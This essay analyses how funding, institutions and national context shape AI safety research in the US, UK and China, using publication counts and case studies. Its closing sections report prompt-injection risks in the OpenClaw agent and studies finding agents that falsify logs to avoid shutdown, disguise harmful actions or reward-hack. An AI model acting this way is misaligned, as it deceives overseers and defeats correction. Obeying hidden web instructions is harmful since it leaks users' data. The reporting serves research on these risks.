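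Donors influence what beginners study by funding training programmes. MATS, for example, pairs new researchers with mentors, and a beginner usually learns whatever the mentor studies. Applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years. Transformer reports that a close-knit group of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for a sizeable share of such programmes. *Field Building Analysis* estimates that moving one person into the field costs between $5,000 and $40,000, so a donor can create specialists fairly cheaply. The same analysis reports a complaint that the programmes focus too much on producing researchers.

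Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, may have benefited from this system. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blames Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, gave another explanation in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

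Social ties probably narrow the agenda as well. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently recruited a team, told Transformer that strangers take more work to vet than people he knows. David Krueger, one of the CoinRun researchers, asked colleagues outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual machine-learning conferences. A common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A community like this can move quickly, but someone with a different threat model may never get an interview.

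### Who counts as a safety researcher

The estimate of 600 technical researchers depends on what counts as safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that counts any project meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organizations talk about their work. Under this definition, the field would include every engineer who tests a robot arm for collisions, so it would be much larger and less dependent on a few foundations.

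In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) largely accepts Ahmed and colleagues' description but doubts that the term belongs to any one community. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a loosely shared idea that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety problem, while a 2024 California bill was mainly about mass casualties and severe financial damage, so a model could satisfy either document while failing the other.

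The vagueness of the term "AI safety" is useful to funders, because a foundation worried about extinction and a ministry worried about cyberattacks can both support the same test of a model's hacking ability. But published research does seem to be divided between safety and ethics. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that researchers mostly connect with others in their own field, with only fragile links between the two. This supports the view that safety researchers form a distinct community, although people who study different things would form separate clusters even if they had the same donors.

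### Company salaries and British public money

Philanthropy was more dominant when Ahmed and colleagues wrote than it is now. Companies offer much higher pay and access to the newest models. The average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer.

Companies can also influence which topics researchers study without forbidding any. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. The employee said the process shaped which projects people would take on, because they didn't want to spend months on a paper that might never be published. This is one anonymous person's account, but the caution it describes resembles what Kempner found among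 American researchers in other fields.

Public money has grown too. A 2026 dataset of 323 documented events in the field's history since 2005 lists about $764 million in individual grants. They include $159 million connected with Britain's AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research. The dataset lists only $20 million for the National Science Foundation, the main American agency for basic research in computer science. The list is surely incomplete, but Transformer likewise reports that American federal agencies have little interest in alignment research.

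British and American safety researchers read the same forums, apply to the same donors and often move between the same employers. The large gap in public funding therefore looks like a difference in government policy, not research culture. An alignment researcher in London can seek money from a state institute, including from its £15 million fund, while a similar researcher in California would probably have to ask a foundation or join a company. In the dataset, government bodies appear mainly alongside governance and institution-building, and companies and researchers mainly alongside technical work.

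### Professors and a state-backed laboratory in China

Concordia AI's July 2026 report identified 28 key groups in China that study severe risks from advanced AI, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) had identified 11 key groups.

Professors need results they can publish, and benchmarks are a convenient way to get them. A doctoral student can write a set of dangerous requests, run them on a dozen downloadable models and have a table of scores within months. Other researchers who use the benchmark then cite it. A year-long study of how an AI agent behaves in a real office is much harder to turn into a paper, even if it matters more. American professors have the same incentives, so a Chinese preference for benchmarks might reflect the number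 of professors in the sample more than anything specific to China.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is not a university, co-wrote about one in ten of the papers that Concordia AI counted, more than any other institution. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that do work similar to that of the British and American safety institutes, describes it as a government-backed laboratory whose stated focus was mainly to support China's AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs, rather than safety. The laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for comparing models on many tests, which includes other groups' safety benchmarks for qualities such as truthfulness and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. It has also produced its own safety benchmark, SALAD-Bench.

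A laboratory with this mission has good reason to build tests that many developers can use, and less reason to ask whether companies should build a model at all. Safety then becomes one more property to measure, alongside skill in mathematics and translation.

Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the AI safety group at TC260, the standards committee. AI Safety in China reports that the group's vice-chairs come from bodies including CAICT and a research institute of the police ministry. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". A young researcher in Shanghai who wants to study such risks therefore has a powerful supporter and can hope to see the work used in a standard. It is less clear whether Zhou is following an official agenda or setting it.

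Research grants may support alignment work without mentioning alignment. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, a state agency that funds university research, has called for proposals on explainable, generalizable AI. A project on whether a game-playing agent has learned to seek a coin or just to run right could qualify under either term, because it would explain what a network learned and test it in a new situation. A project to improve medical image recognition could qualify too. The call is therefore evidence that public money is available for questions related to alignment, but counting its whole budget as safety funding would greatly overstate the amount.

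Some leading scientists have tried to give the work its own institution. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose name pairs safety with development, much as TC260 pairs rules with innovation. Singer and colleagues call the association's appearance a pivotal moment but expect it to face substantial challenges in China.

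### Why China has few independent groups

In a ChinaTalk essay of 5 October 2026, Nick Corvino, a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that China's independent safety groups have "basically no money". EconoTimes reports his argument that philanthropy is limited and full-time jobs are few, so both funding and the law favour established institutions.

Under China's law on overseas NGOs, a foreign non-profit that wants to fund activities in the country must either register an office there or carry out a temporary project through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary project has to go through the partner's bank account and be accounted for separately. The partner can therefore reject a topic before any official sees it, and a university that depends on the state will probably prefer a project on robust image recognition to one on whether the government should halt AI development.

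China's charity law, as amended in 2023, says that charity upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. The statement is general and doesn't ban any research topic, but someone who sets up an independent institute to criticize official AI policy would have reason to be nervous about it.

Chinese donors have plenty of money for science. *Giving China 2024*, a report from Tsinghua University and Yishan Data, estimated that charitable organizations received 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023, about three quarters of it from companies. Of that total, 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) went to scientific research, more than 15 times the estimate for all philanthropic spending on AI safety the following year. Nobody has published how much reached AI safety, so Corvino's description rests on knowledge of the field rather than financial records.

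Corvino and EconoTimes mainly discuss the prospects of independents. The absence of independents matters less if a professor can do the same work, and a researcher with a permanent university post may well have more freedom than an American who needs a new grant every year. China probably lacks people whose job is to study questions that universities don't reward and companies don't like. If Chinese researchers want to do such work and can't get paid for it, the work is undone science in the strict sense.

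Concordia AI, led by Brian Tse, is a partial exception. *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Tse, describes it as a Beijing-based social enterprise. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that developers' safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Chinese companies have no obvious reason to commission such a comparison. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a second version of the monitoring platform behind this finding, launched in July 2026.

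Foreign interest in the Chinese field is growing. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, an example of the kind of career advice that Ahmed and colleagues study, says that more organizations now do promising work in and with China than in 2018. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving advertised for grantmakers with a background in China. It may want to fund only research about China done abroad, but if it tries to fund Chinese groups, it will have to deal with the partner rule.

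### What Chinese companies test and what they publish

A Chinese company has to worry first about losing permission to sell its product. For example, new rules on AI companions ban virtual partners and family members for minors. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that companies must also offer modes for different age groups and obtain parental consent for users under 14. The final rules dropped some draft requirements that would have been hard to implement at scale.

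A company that sells AI companions now needs to recognize a thirteen-year-old who claims to be twenty, and to detect when a friendly conversation has become romantic. These are difficult research problems, and solving them would clearly benefit children. But the rule gives the company no reason to check whether the companion has learned a wrong goal, unless that goal leads to a forbidden conversation. CAICT's voluntary certificates work similarly.

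Companies also study misbehaviour because it makes their products worse. A coding agent that cheats to pass a test leaves the customer with a broken program, regardless of regulation. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents and a new safety department at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

Very little of the companies' testing reaches the public. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives its results, citing Reuters:

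| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result for that model, available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result for that model, available only later | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some disclosure, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The count measures disclosure, and the companies may have run many more tests in private. Chinese rules require extensive testing of public chatbots, but companies show those results to a regulator. Publishing them would show customers and rivals where the model is weak. The total may include many small variants of one model, which would lower the percentage without making anyone less safe. SemiAnalysis looked only at Chinese companies here, so the figure can't show that American ones are more open.

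The low figure still affects research. Anthropic published enough about its models' intrusions for outsiders to argue over the cause, and METR could review Anthropic's risk report. If a model from one of the nine Chinese companies did something similar in a private test, a professor in Beijing would probably have to rediscover it. Papers are also a poor guide to what companies work on, because engineers, unlike professors, usually don't need to publish to advance their careers.

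### Whether topics follow money

Money could lead researchers to a topic, or a topic could become popular first and attract money. The 2026 dataset on the field's history allows a rough comparison because it includes both grants and counts of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

| Topic | Listed grants | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of AI | $0.4 million in 2018, $18.4 million in 2023 | Publications lagged behind the money |
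| Mechanistic interpretability | About $1 million in all | 34 preprints in 2020, 657 in 2025 |
| AI control | Redwood's grants fell from $17.3 million in 2022 to $5.3 million in 2023 | Redwood had a formal research agenda by 2023 |

In AI governance, funding came before research, which seems natural because there was no large profession of AI policy researchers, and donors had to pay for institutes before those institutes could publish anything.

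Interpretability looks like the opposite case, since it received about 37 times as much attention as its grants would predict. But the dataset leaves out company salaries, and Chris Olah, whose *Circuits* article helped launch the topic in March 2020, went on to help found Anthropic. The listed grants are too small to have funded hundreds of papers, so Hendrycks is probably wrong if he means that grantmakers paid for the boom directly. A company's salaries and reputation could have driven the boom without appearing in any list of grants.

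Another safety topic grew even faster once it became useful to business. Preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The method came partly from alignment research, but by 2025 it was a standard way of making chatbots, and many of the people improving it presumably had no interest in loss of control.

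FTX's bankruptcy is the closest thing to an experiment, because it cut off money for reasons unrelated to the research. Its Future Fund made $18.7 million in named grants for AI safety between February and August 2022, including $6.6 million for Redwood. After the bankruptcy the grants stopped, and some recipients had to return money. Redwood continued with AI control, and Ahmed and colleagues found that the wider community also survived. Topics can therefore outlast a funder, at least for a while. This evidence is weak, however, because Open Philanthropy remained and shared many of the Future Fund's ideas, and Redwood may still have been spending earlier grants.

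Agent foundations is one topic that apparently became harder to fund because researchers' expectations about AGI changed. It is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and decide, whatever it is built from. By 2020 many researchers expected powerful AI to come from large neural networks, and the dataset's compiler thinks donors then lost interest in theory that wasn't about such networks. MIRI, the institute where this research began, moved to communications and policy in 2024. But the donors' motives are the compiler's interpretation, and MIRI also changed its own mission, so funding may not be the only reason for the move.

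The dataset's broad trends are less reliable than these cases. Work on foundations and strategy falls from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, but the 67% is six of only nine events. The compiler also searched recent years much more thoroughly. The public funders named in the dataset are Western, so it can't show whether funding shapes which topics Chinese researchers study.

Concordia AI's count of key AI safety research groups in China rose from 11 to 28 in about two years, although independent organizations had hardly any money. Concordia AI may have become better at finding groups, and Chinese AI research was growing anyway. Even so, university professors seem to have taken up the subject without waiting for wealthy donors worried about extinction. They already had salaries, students and downloadable models, none of which depended on such donors.

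## What publication counts show about national differences

Papers are easier to count than research groups because databases collect them in bulk and record their dates and their authors' institutions. If national research cultures lead scientists to study different dangers, the topics of published papers should differ by country.

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, which is part of CSET. It attributes 11,829 AI safety papers published from 2019 through 2024 to American institutions and 6,772 to Chinese ones. Annual output grew by 66% in the United States over that period and 365% in China.

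### What the Observatory counts as safety

These totals cover much more than misgeneralization and loss of control. ETO includes a paper if its main subject is how to make AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. That covers alignment, but also explaining a model's decisions, removing bias, and keeping a model accurate when its input is noisy or an attacker has tampered with it. Work on preventing deaths from self-driving cars would qualify too.

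ETO leaves out most research on privacy, as well as slow and indirect effects, such as AI destabilizing certain types of government. It also excludes research agendas, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Google DeepMind's plan for AGI safety would probably not count.

ETO trained a program to apply this definition to nearly two million AI papers, which were too many to label by hand. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each one as relevant to safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the staff 75% of the time. ETO used 83 rules of thumb to help train the program, most of them based on keywords, venues or dates. In testing, 73% of the papers the program flagged were ones staff had judged relevant, and it flagged 80% of all the papers they had judged relevant.

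### How much each country specializes in safety

China publishes far more AI papers than the United States, so the totals alone are a poor guide to priorities. A specialisation index corrects for this by dividing a topic's share of one country's AI papers by its share of the world's AI papers:

index = (country's safety papers ÷ country's AI papers) ÷ (world's safety papers ÷ world's AI papers)

An index of 1 means that a country publishes on safety as often as the world does.

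The best-known figures are old, covering 2017 to 2021. Semafor used ETO's data to report that safety accounted for 5% of American AI papers, 1% of Chinese ones and 2% of those worldwide. Dividing each country's share by the worldwide share gives an index of 2.5 for the United States and 0.5 for China.

The periods don't quite match, because the worldwide figure covers 2017 to 2022, but rounding matters more. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety papers, and its *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million AI papers for the same years, so the world share was closer to 2.5%. Dividing a country's share of the world's safety papers by its share of all AI papers is safer and algebraically gives the same index. For 2017 to 2022, this gives 40 ÷ 18 = 2.2 for the United States and 12 ÷ 25 = 0.5 for China.

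ETO's newest totals, for 2019 to 2024, list 459,932 AI papers for China and 261,681 for the United States. Its percentages imply a world total of about 1.84 million AI papers, of which about 56,000, or 3.0%, concern safety.

| Country | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | Growth | Safety as a share of its AI papers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 4.5% | 1.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 3.9% | 1.3 |
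| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 3.2% | 1.1 |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 1.2% | 0.4 |

An American AI paper is about three times as likely as a Chinese one to be about safety in this broad sense. But China's index is no lower than Japan's and slightly higher than India's. An explanation based on the Communist Party or on Chinese ideas about AGI would have to account for the similar results in Japan and India, whose politics differ from China's.

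The gap is also closing. The number of Chinese AI papers grew by 119%, and the number of Chinese safety papers grew faster, so safety's share of Chinese AI research roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024. The American share rose by about a quarter. If every total had grown at a steady annual rate, an American AI paper would have been 4.4 times as likely as a Chinese one to be about safety in 2019 and 2.6 times as likely in 2024. Actual growth was less steady, so these two figures are rough.

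Safety's share of AI papers also varies widely among Chinese institutions. It is 4.1% at Tsinghua University and 4.8% at Tencent, close to the American average, but only 1.9% at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Chinese total also includes 1,834 AI papers from the State Grid Corporation, an electricity company that presumably needs demand forecasting more than alignment research. American companies still publish a larger share of their AI papers on safety than Chinese companies do, with 7.0% at Microsoft and 7.9% at Amazon.

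ETO also looks separately at the most-cited tenth of each year's papers, which helps show whether China's total consists largely of papers that few people read. American institutions contributed to 30% of the top-cited safety papers, Chinese institutions to 16%, British to 6% and German to 5%. About 14% of American safety papers were in this group, as were about 14% of Chinese ones. China's index also remains about 0.5 when only top-cited papers are counted, both in safety and in AI overall, so weak papers don't explain the gap.

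### Papers on robots and language models

If Chinese researchers preferred embodied AI and American researchers preferred scaling, the index should be high for robotics in China and for language models in the United States. ETO has publication counts for several related topics.

| Topic, 2019–2024 | China's share of papers | US share of papers | China's index | US index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 26% | 15% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
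| Autonomy, including self-driving | 19% | 18% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Large language models | 29% | 15% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Language processing | 18% | 15% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| AI safety | 12% | 21% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In ETO's latest figures, robotics makes up about 14% of AI papers in both China and the United States, and in China it grew more slowly than AI as a whole. These figures don't show a Chinese preference for robotics, though in an earlier edition, covering 2017 to 2022, Chinese researchers leaned more towards it than Americans did. The latest data end in 2024, so they don't include the boom in embodied AI papers that followed the Chinese government's 2025 plans.

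Autonomy is a smaller field of about 23,000 papers that also includes systems of several cooperating agents. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes it as "led by China". China publishes the most papers in the field, but autonomy makes up a larger share of American AI papers than of Chinese ones. This may change, since Chinese output in the field grew by 268% and American output by 28%.

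Whether China or the United States specializes more in the scaling route depends on the category used. ETO puts China slightly ahead in large language models but the United States ahead in language processing. Neither category measures researchers' belief in scaling. ETO identifies language-processing papers with a program trained on the subject tags of preprints. For large language models, it uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarize each paper in one sentence and then classify the summary. China has 37,377 papers in the language-model category and only 34,592 in language processing, so the first must include papers that the second leaves out.

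Japan's figures don't fit the idea that building robots directs attention to physical harm. Robotics accounts for 30% of Japanese AI papers, more than twice the share in China or the United States, yet Japan's safety index is only 0.5. Germany has a robotics share of 19% and a safety index of 1.3. One possible reason for Japan's low index is that papers on how hard a robot arm presses on a worker's hand may contain none of the keywords that ETO's program searches for. They would then count as robotics but not as safety.

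### Concordia AI's count of frontier papers

Concordia AI uses a much narrower definition. For *The State of AI Safety in China*, it collected papers on frontier AI to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. Frontier AI here meant mainly large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. Concordia left out many safety papers because they studied smaller models. It also left out subjects that it classed as security, such as protecting a model's files from theft.

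| Period | Chinese frontier safety papers per month |
|---|---|
| Seven months from spring 2023 | 6 on average |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 on average |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

EconoTimes reported the last two figures. Each covers a single month, and monthly counts can be unusual because researchers hurry to finish papers before conference deadlines. Even so, the number has probably grown several times over. Some of the growth may reflect the spread of large models, since a robustness study on a small network in 2022 would not have counted, but the same study on a large model in 2026 would.

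Concordia AI counted 15 papers a month in early 2024, a rate of about 180 a year. ETO attributes an average of about 1,100 papers a year to Chinese institutions over its six-year period, and more towards the end, so most of the papers in ETO's Chinese total are probably not about frontier risks. A comparison with the United States would need an American list compiled by the same rules, which Concordia AI doesn't have.

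Concordia AI also sorted the 2023–2024 papers by topic. Alignment, which includes making models forget dangerous knowledge, was the most common topic. Chinese teams also worked on robustness to attacks, on watermarks and deepfakes, and on tests for abilities such as helping to make chemical weapons. Tianjin University's OpenEval benchmark tested for power-seeking and self-awareness. Few papers covered interpretability.

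Concordia AI's list has few interpretability papers despite the field's boom elsewhere, but this may reflect how the list was selected rather than a national difference. Concordia AI points out that its selection rule removed many interpretability papers because they used models smaller than the frontier ones. An American list compiled under the same rule might also have few.

Some Chinese work tests models for local values. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark measures whether a model respects Chinese values such as harmony, as well as whether it is harmless. This difference in what researchers measure has more to do with which values a model should have than with which dangers people fear.

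### Why the national shares conflict

ETO counts only papers with an English title or abstract. It says Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain, and warns readers to interpret its figures on China with particular care. Including papers available only in Chinese would lower China's index further if they are mostly about industrial uses of AI. But if engineers publish their work on robot accidents in Chinese journals, including that work would raise the index and change the mix of topics.

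Even the same publisher can change its language criteria for counting papers. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2026) used CSET data that covered both English and Chinese. Its April 2026 update, *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), covers only papers with an English title or abstract. Someone who compared China's share before and after the update could mistake the effect of the new criteria for a change in Chinese research.

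It is also unclear what makes a paper Chinese. ETO assigns papers to countries by the authors' institutions at the time and counts a joint paper once for each country. The paper on the robot scout experiment would therefore count as both American and Chinese, although most of the experiment took place in California. Concordia AI's list of Chinese groups includes Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia and a team at ByteDance whose safety researchers were based in the United States.

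Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, divides each joint paper between countries and puts China's share of AI publications at nearly 36% in 2025. ETO puts it at 25% for 2019 to 2024. Both figures may be right, since they differ in database, period and method. For the same reason, dividing China's 12% share of safety papers in ETO's data by Hung's 36% would give a meaningless index of 0.3.

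The oddest change is in the American share of safety papers. It was 40% for 2017 to 2022, 30% for 2018 to 2023 according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, and 21% for 2019 to 2024 in the newest edition. The totals rule out a rapid American decline as the main explanation. In the middle edition, 30% of about 45,000 papers is about 13,500. The newest edition dropped 2018 and added 2024, when American output was much higher, so the American total should have risen, but it fell to 11,829.

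ETO must therefore have changed which papers it counts as safety or which country it assigns them to. It says the new edition has more accurate data on authors' institutions. Many papers still have no country assigned, and these count towards the world total but not towards any country's. We can't conclude from the fall in the American index from 2.2 to 1.5 that American researchers became less interested in safety.

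Errors by ETO's program could also distort the comparison. About 27% of the 56,000 papers it flags as safety research, or roughly 15,000, are not about safety. They come from the other 1.8 million AI papers, and China has far more of those than the United States. If the program wrongly flagged the same fraction of each country's non-safety papers, more than half of China's 6,772 flagged papers would be mistakes, compared with less than a fifth of the American ones. An American AI paper would then be nearly six times as likely as a Chinese one to be about safety, rather than three times.

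The error could also run in the opposite direction, because the program may recognize the vocabulary of American safety workshops more easily than the terms Chinese engineers use for similar work. Nobody has published the program's error rate for each country, so the threefold gap is a rough estimate. The direction of the gap is more certain, because the gap appears in every edition and among the most-cited papers.

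### Volume or topics

The counts indicate that China and the United States publish different amounts of safety research, both in total and relative to their other AI research. They don't show whether Chinese and American safety researchers study different problems, because ETO's safety category combines bias, explanation, robustness, alignment and accidents. Two countries could have the same index value while studying entirely different topics.

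The narrower evidence shows considerable overlap. In 2026, AI Safety in China described a wave of Chinese papers on agents that put finishing a task before safety, or that disguise misaligned actions as legitimate. Anthropic's investigators found similar behaviour in the Claude incidents. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* nevertheless judged Chinese evaluation of frontier risks far less mature than American and British safety work. That difference in maturity could exist even if researchers in all three countries studied the same problems.

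No published dataset breaks risks down by both country and route, so we can't tell whether their lists differ. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) comes fairly close on risks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to find recurring themes in 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,770 on AI ethics, then coded the risks and remedies in the papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and the safety papers more with anticipated dangers from capable systems. But the safety collection draws on a list of selected laboratories and researchers, and the only Chinese groups named on it are two at Tsinghua, so it can't show what Chinese researchers as a whole study.

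### How to build the missing table

A team could start from all AI papers in a given period, including those in Chinese databases, and divide credit for joint papers between countries. Coders would then record which harm each paper addresses and which machine it studies, judging the machine by the experiment rather than by the author's remarks about AGI. Some papers would need two codes, such as the Shanghai benchmark for household robots, which tests a language model that controls a simulated body.

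The coders would have to read both languages, since *anquan* in a Chinese abstract can mean safety from accidents or security against cyberattacks. An AI model could do most of the reading. The forum post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database built this way to help people find relevant work. People would still have to check a sample from each country and language separately, or the table's error rates would be unknown, as ETO's are.

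A hypothetical example shows why the table needs to include routes as well as countries and risks. Suppose two countries each publish 1,000 safety papers. The first publishes 400 about robots and 600 about language models, while the second publishes 100 and 900. In both countries, half of the robot papers and 2% of the language-model papers deal with physical harm. The first country therefore publishes 212 papers on physical harm and the second 68, even though researchers studying the same type of system address physical harm at the same rate in both countries.

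A statistical model can separate the two effects:

log n_crk = a_cr + b_rk + d_ck

Here n_crk is the expected number of papers from country c on route r and risk k. The term a_cr reflects how much each country publishes on each route, and b_rk reflects how often researchers on a route study a risk, whatever their country. These two terms account for all the paper counts in the made-up example. The remaining term, d_ck, is a country's tendency to study a risk regardless of route. A large d_ck would be evidence of a national difference in problem choice, though regulation or funding could cause that difference as easily as culture.

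The small number of papers would be a problem. At 57 a month, China would produce 684 frontier safety papers a year, or 38 for each combination of three routes and six risks if they were spread evenly, but the real distribution would be very uneven. Concordia AI's rules favour large models, so a year's papers might include hardly any on spiking networks or injuries caused by robots. The team would have to add safety research on smaller systems and combine several years of papers, and the researchers' interests might have changed during that time.

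## How safety problems cross borders

Researchers' interests change partly because people, software and documents move between countries. Doctoral students in Shanghai and Boston can download the same model, run the same benchmark on it and cite the same papers. National differences in what researchers study may therefore fade before anyone has measured them properly.

Shared software probably does the most to make safety research similar across countries. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, released AgentDoG, a program for detecting unsafe behaviour in AI agents and explaining what went wrong. AI Safety in China reports that the laboratory built versions on both Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models, and compared them with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Joint papers have a similar effect. Duan Yawen of Concordia AI co-wrote an index of the safety features of agents already in use, and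 anyone who relies on that index also adopts its criteria for which features matter.

### What Zhu Songchun took to Beijing

In 2020 Zhu Songchun left the University of California, Los Angeles for Peking University. SCMP's *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US* reports that he would lead the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and help the authorities set up a new institute. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* says his case isn't unusual and also mentions Harry Shum, a Microsoft executive who joined Tsinghua the same year.

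In April 2020, when Zhu Songchun still gave UCLA as his address, *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) called for AI that handles "big tasks" with "small data", which is still his slogan in Beijing. He was the last of the paper's twelve authors, and the first was Yixin Zhu of the same laboratory. If research questions depended mainly on a country's culture or money, Zhu Songchun's should have changed after the move, at least gradually.

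The paper is about computer vision. Most programs at the time identified what was in a picture and where, but Zhu and colleagues wanted programs to infer things that aren't visible in it. In one picture, a dog seems to float until the viewer realizes that it is standing on a glass table. A ketchup bottle in the same scene is upside down because someone wants gravity to bring the sauce to the opening. Zhu and colleagues named five kinds of knowledge that a program needs for such inferences: functionality, physics, intent, causality and utility. Utility, meaning what someone prefers, is close to "value" in the later Tong Test.

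So the core of the Beijing programme already existed in California. The safety argument is harder to date. The paper's abstract lists tool use, planning, utility inference and social learning as applications, but not safety, whereas Zhu now presents built-in values as a solution to AGI safety. The move can't fully explain this change, because most of the robot scout experiment on value alignment took place in California. The research has since expanded from inferring what people want, as in the vision paper and the scout experiment, to also examining what the agent itself wants, as in the Tong Test.

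Zhu kept studying the same questions after he changed countries and funders. But he moved to direct an institute founded on his own ideas, so nobody was pressing him to change them. A young researcher who returns to a junior post and needs a grant might adapt much faster. Zhu's career also shows how hard it is to assign an idea to a country, since he spent years in Los Angeles working on his supposedly Chinese approach.

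### OpenClaw

In early 2026 many people in China began using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out computer tasks for its user. AI Safety in China describes a series of official warnings. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database reported "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned that a web page could contain hidden instructions that make the agent leak data. It also mentioned the risks of malicious plugins and of the agent misunderstanding what the user wants. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.

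That danger also comes first in the minister's September essay. Government bodies in one country therefore drew different lessons from the same software, each in line with its own job.

Researchers also responded quickly. Tsinghua and the payments company Ant Group proposed a security framework covering the agent's whole life cycle, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute built an auditing tool. A team from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, using and removing OpenClaw safely. It later published a 90-page report on agents in general that lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaks and unauthorized use of tools, but the report also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene.

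China was already drafting standards for agents, and 13 Chinese companies had signed commitments on agent safety in early February. OpenClaw probably made this existing interest in agent safety a higher priority.

Outside China, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 people from 13 countries discussed that May, links OpenClaw to both security and alignment problems. It recommends confining agents to restricted environments, giving them verifiable identities and testing them more thoroughly. A companion report adds principles such as granting an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. The agenda also cites a 2026 document on agents from the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so an American standards body has addressed the subject as well as the Chinese standards committee.

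CNCERT and the Singapore group both worried about hijacked agents, since a hidden instruction works equally well in any country. The Singapore group also reported fears that agents able to earn money and keep themselves running might become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". CNCERT was advising the public about a product, while the Singapore group was planning research and included several members from China, so this difference should not be read as a national one. It would be fairer to compare CNCERT's warnings with those of its American or European counterparts about the same versions of OpenClaw.

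### Chinese tests for deception and loss of control

Chinese researchers also study agents that misbehave without being hacked. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten models tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. AI Safety in China reports that eight of the models behaved badly more than 65% of the time. One trigger was self-preservation, as when an agent that expected to be shut down falsified its logs. Another was loyalty to a particular person or group at others' expense.

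In that study, better reasoning changed the model's misbehaviour from strategic deception to open rule-breaking, which the model then justified, but didn't make misbehaviour less common. A team at Fudan University found almost the reverse. In its automated tests, weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what they were doing. The two teams used different tests, so both results may be right, but together they don't support a simple rule about how deception changes with ability.

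State-backed testers have moved in the same direction. In February 2026, CAICT released a second version of its safety benchmark, which includes deception, self-awareness and loss of control. However, AI Safety in China notes that CAICT's testing plans for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list.

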